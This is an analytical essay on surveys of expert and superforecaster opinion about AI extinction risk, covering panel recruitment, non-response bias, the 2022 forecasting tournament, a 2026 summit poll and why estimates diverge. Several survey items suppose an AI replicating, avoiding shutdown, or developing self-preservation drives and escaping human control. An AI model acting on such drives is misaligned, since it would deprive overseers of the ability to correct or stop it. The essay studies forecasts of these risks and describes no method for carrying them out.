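Everyone who answered Anthropic's staff surveys had chosen to work at an AI company, which is another problem, and one that a better model of research wouldn't fix. Other surveys have similar problems, because their results depend on how researchers find experts and which experts reply.

### How people get onto a panel

AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues to its surveys. The rule is easy to check and doesn't favor any opinion about risk, but a paper on image recognition doesn't show that its author has thought about AI takeovers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates, presumably because people who find a technology frightening are less likely to build it. Knowing the technical difficulties could instead raise their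 estimates.

Researchers can also choose people by employer. Karger and colleagues randomly picked research and engineering staff at AI companies for their study of AI and the economy. These employees may have seen unreleased systems, but their income depends on the industry.

Personal recommendations turn up good people whom a search of publications would miss, but people tend to recommend those who think as they do. This tendency was useful for the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which needed experts who were worried about AI risk. It found some of them through the wider effective altruism movement, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

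The MIT panel accepted volunteers and had each expert rate only the risks in their own field, and people often enter a field because its subject worries them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the researchers chose specialists over forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge, though the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters' would be.

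Superforecasters are the only group selected for their past accuracy. Most of them scored in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is mainly on questions that resolve within about two years, and it may not carry over to AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

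### The people who don't answer

When only 15% of the people invited to a survey answer it, the median view of everyone invited depends mostly on the other 85%. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom worried about this when they surveyed several groups in the early 2010s about when AI would reach human level. In their account of the survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they quote a conference speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and thought any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

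If many people didn't respond because they found the question silly, the survey's dates for human-level AI would be too early. Müller and Bostrom therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random and sent them personal emails urging them to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group. This is mildly reassuring, but the other 25 still didn't answer, and they may have been the ones who found the question silliest.

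Paying experts doesn't ensure a representative sample. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and they had fewer publications in top journals. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economist, which noticeably changed some long-run employment forecasts. Weighting for traits such as age or continent can't correct for an attitude that nobody measured among the people who declined.

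### The 2022 tournament

The largest direct comparison of experts and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams over several stages. The experts specialised in different dangers, and only about 30 specialised in AI. The tournament awarded prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better.

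Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts divided by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
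| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups differed most about the near future, although ratios between such small probabilities aren't very reliable. Individual estimates varied far more than the group medians. Excluding the few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

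The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. The Forecasting Research Institute advertised for them and approached organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The reader guessed that experts who spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, while long tournaments are a normal hobby for superforecasters.

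LEAP, which recruited experts for their standing in their fields, offers a rough check on whether recruitment affected the tournament's results. In 2026 its median expert gave a 2% chance of the same kind of AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with 5% from the tournament's AI experts in 2022. AI had advanced enormously between the two surveys, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate. Recruitment is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters, though the people and the surveys also differed in other ways.

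### Four months of argument

Very few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several participants later blamed the format. One never felt connected to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and waited so long for feedback on forecasts that they no longer clearly remembered their reasoning. Another wanted voice calls instead of comment threads. A third thought team loyalty might have made people stubborn.

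One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes. One of these was when AGI would become dangerous if it weren't aligned, which is a question about the capability threshold. The superforecaster also guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful AI would be this century.

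The format can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarial collaboration of 2023 fixed most of these faults and its participants hardly converged either.

### Does a good record on short questions help?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers instead had participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who predicted well. Hadshar reports that people who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at these predictions put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

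That top fifth was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may come only from knowing one another.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. But they weren't equally accurate about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

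| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four came about largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts' view by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

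They are also evidence about the speed of progress, and a forecaster who misjudges that speed can still be right about the danger. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

Skill on short-term questions may still help with long-term ones. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the typical participant failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such questions barely separate good forecasters from mediocre ones, so a real link between skill and views on risk could easily go unnoticed. More questions resolve in 2030. For now, a good track record is a reason to prefer someone's forecast of next year's test scores, but it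 adds little support to their estimate of the chance of extinction.

### The leaders' summit

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on these risks full-time. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, surveyed people due to attend. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers.

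The attendees' median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures cover every cause, and attendees interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

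The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. The median attendee gave this a 50% chance by 2033. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in expected AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06), so most of the disagreement among attendees had other sources.

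One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended essays by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the summit might have missed, including academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI. An attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented.

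The organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain views. But they said that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any of them. This fairly answers the complaint about the reading list, which mattered mainly for the survey's questions on how to spend money. It doesn't answer the complaint about invitations, which affects the 25%. A third commenter noted that the dates have the same bias, because someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to make a career of AI safety.

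### Do people worry more when they know the arguments?

Skeptics can argue that safety researchers are worried because the field attracts people who already were, and safety researchers can reply that skeptics haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence on whether skeptics have read them. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

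Many respondents didn't know the field's basic vocabulary. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it fairly well or better. The term refers to the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The abstract overstates respondents' ignorance by saying that only 21% had heard of the term.

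Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. One concept was "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

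The link is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The largest correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and any of the main beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for at most 9% of the variation in a belief. Familiarity was almost uncorrelated with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement that 77% of respondents accepted. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the link comes from them.

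Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings about advanced technology makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three gave such warnings, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to show that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage. The reading also took only five minutes, so a longer course might have had more effect.

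### Four kinds of agreement

Experts can agree about one part of the path to catastrophe and disagree about another. The closest comparisons available cover four parts:

| Part of the path | Question | More worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Date of a 50% chance of AGI, supposing it comes by 2100 (LEAP, 2026) | Experts: 2050 | Superforecasters: 2047 |
| Which capabilities matter | Risk if an evaluator finds that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown / if not (2023 collaboration) | Concerned: 25% / 22.8% | Skeptics: 1% / 0.1% |
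| Catastrophe once AI is capable | Extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070 (2022 tournament) | AI experts: 6% | Superforecasters: 1% |
| Society's response | Chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely used (2023 collaboration) | Concerned: 4% | Skeptics: 20% |

(LEAP didn't select its experts for worry. They are in the first column because experts gave the higher risks in the 2022 tournament.)

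Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about arrival. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The public said 2037. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. The outliers are the people closest to the subject. LEAP's median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do, and the summit's date for AGI is 17 years earlier than LEAP's, even though the summit's definition includes physical jobs and LEAP's doesn't. (LEAP's definition demands more skill at each job, which explains some of the difference.)

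There is much less evidence about which capabilities matter, because researchers have rarely asked different groups about the same list. The 2023 collaboration did, and found that evidence of replication would worry both sides, but reliable programming would worry only one.

The groups disagree most about how likely a catastrophe is once AI is capable. The gaps between their estimates range from sixfold in the tournament to well over a hundredfold in the 2023 collaboration, which recruited people because they disagreed.

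The groups also differ about how society will respond, though the evidence for this is mostly written comments. In the tournament, some teams argued that people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems because of the danger, while others expected people to hand over control for the sake of efficiency. The groups disagreed less about priorities than about the risk. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one.

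### The threshold or what follows it

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or AI that changed the world just as much. Hadshar compares the answers with what the same people had said without that assumption:

| Chance of human extinction | 78 superforecasters | AI experts (21 to 23 people) |
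|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When everyone assumes the same arrival date for AGI, the gap between the groups' answers shrinks only from ninefold to sixfold, so they disagree about more than when AGI will arrive. The economic forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected suggest the same, though in their study people differed more within groups than between them.

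This seems to show that the groups agree about the threshold and disagree about what happens after it. But AGI, like an APS system, is only a minimum level, and at least 30 years of further progress could follow it before 2100. If an expert expects superintelligence a year after AGI and a superforecaster expects it in 2150, they could answer 6% and 1% even if they have the same threshold for catastrophe in mind.

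The last row of the table fits this explanation. The superforecasters put two thirds of their risk after 2100 (2 of the 3 percentage points), while the AI experts put only a seventh of theirs there. Perhaps the superforecasters think AI will need another century to become capable enough. But their figures also fit a small, fairly steady risk of about 0.02% to 0.03% a year, with no threshold after AGI. A question about extinction within 30 years of superintelligence would help distinguish these two possibilities.

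Field's survey also points to a disagreement about capability. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers and academics gave similar average ratings to the claim that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control (3.71 and 3.35), but differed much more on the claim that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (1.29 and 2.93).

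The first claim is about propensity and the second is close to a claim about feasibility, so the groups in this sample differed more about whether a badly behaved AI could succeed than about whether AI would want to survive. The averages are rough because the sample included so few safety researchers. The off-switch statement also doesn't include a capability level, so an academic who pictured a chatbot could agree with it without having any view about superintelligence.

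### Worldview or information

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed four possible reasons for the disagreement in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might disagree about what will happen in the next few years, or about what will happen much later. Or they might have different worldviews, such as a general belief that the world is fragile or resilient. Karger thinks the 2023 collaboration is evidence against the first two explanations, and that there is significant evidence for differences in long-term expectations and worldviews.

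The best evidence for a difference in worldview comes from subjects other than AI. In the tournament, people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. The ratio for AI was similar, at 7.9, though the gap in percentage points was much larger. Knowing more about AI can't explain the disagreement over nuclear war, a danger that people have studied since 1945.

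Besides a shared worldview, people's habits with small probabilities or the way the experts were recruited could also produce this pattern. Some people write 1% when they mean "very unlikely" and others write 0.01%, which would raise or lower their answers on every subject. The institute also sought experts on all these dangers from organisations devoted to existential risk. A group of, say, historians and chemists, with the same pay and months of discussion, would help to separate these explanations. If their answers on every danger resembled the superforecasters', the high estimates would look more like a feature of the people who study existential risk.

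Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest as an explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more when no result was due that could prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. If so, two people who start with a small disagreement could read the same papers for years without coming closer.

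Some of these people do change their forecasts in response to information. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their forecasts of how much AI will change society by 2040. Their average rose by 0.39 levels on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, about twice as much as the experts' average, which brought the two groups closer together. But in the two projects that tried to change people's estimates of catastrophe through argument, months of discussion changed those estimates very little.
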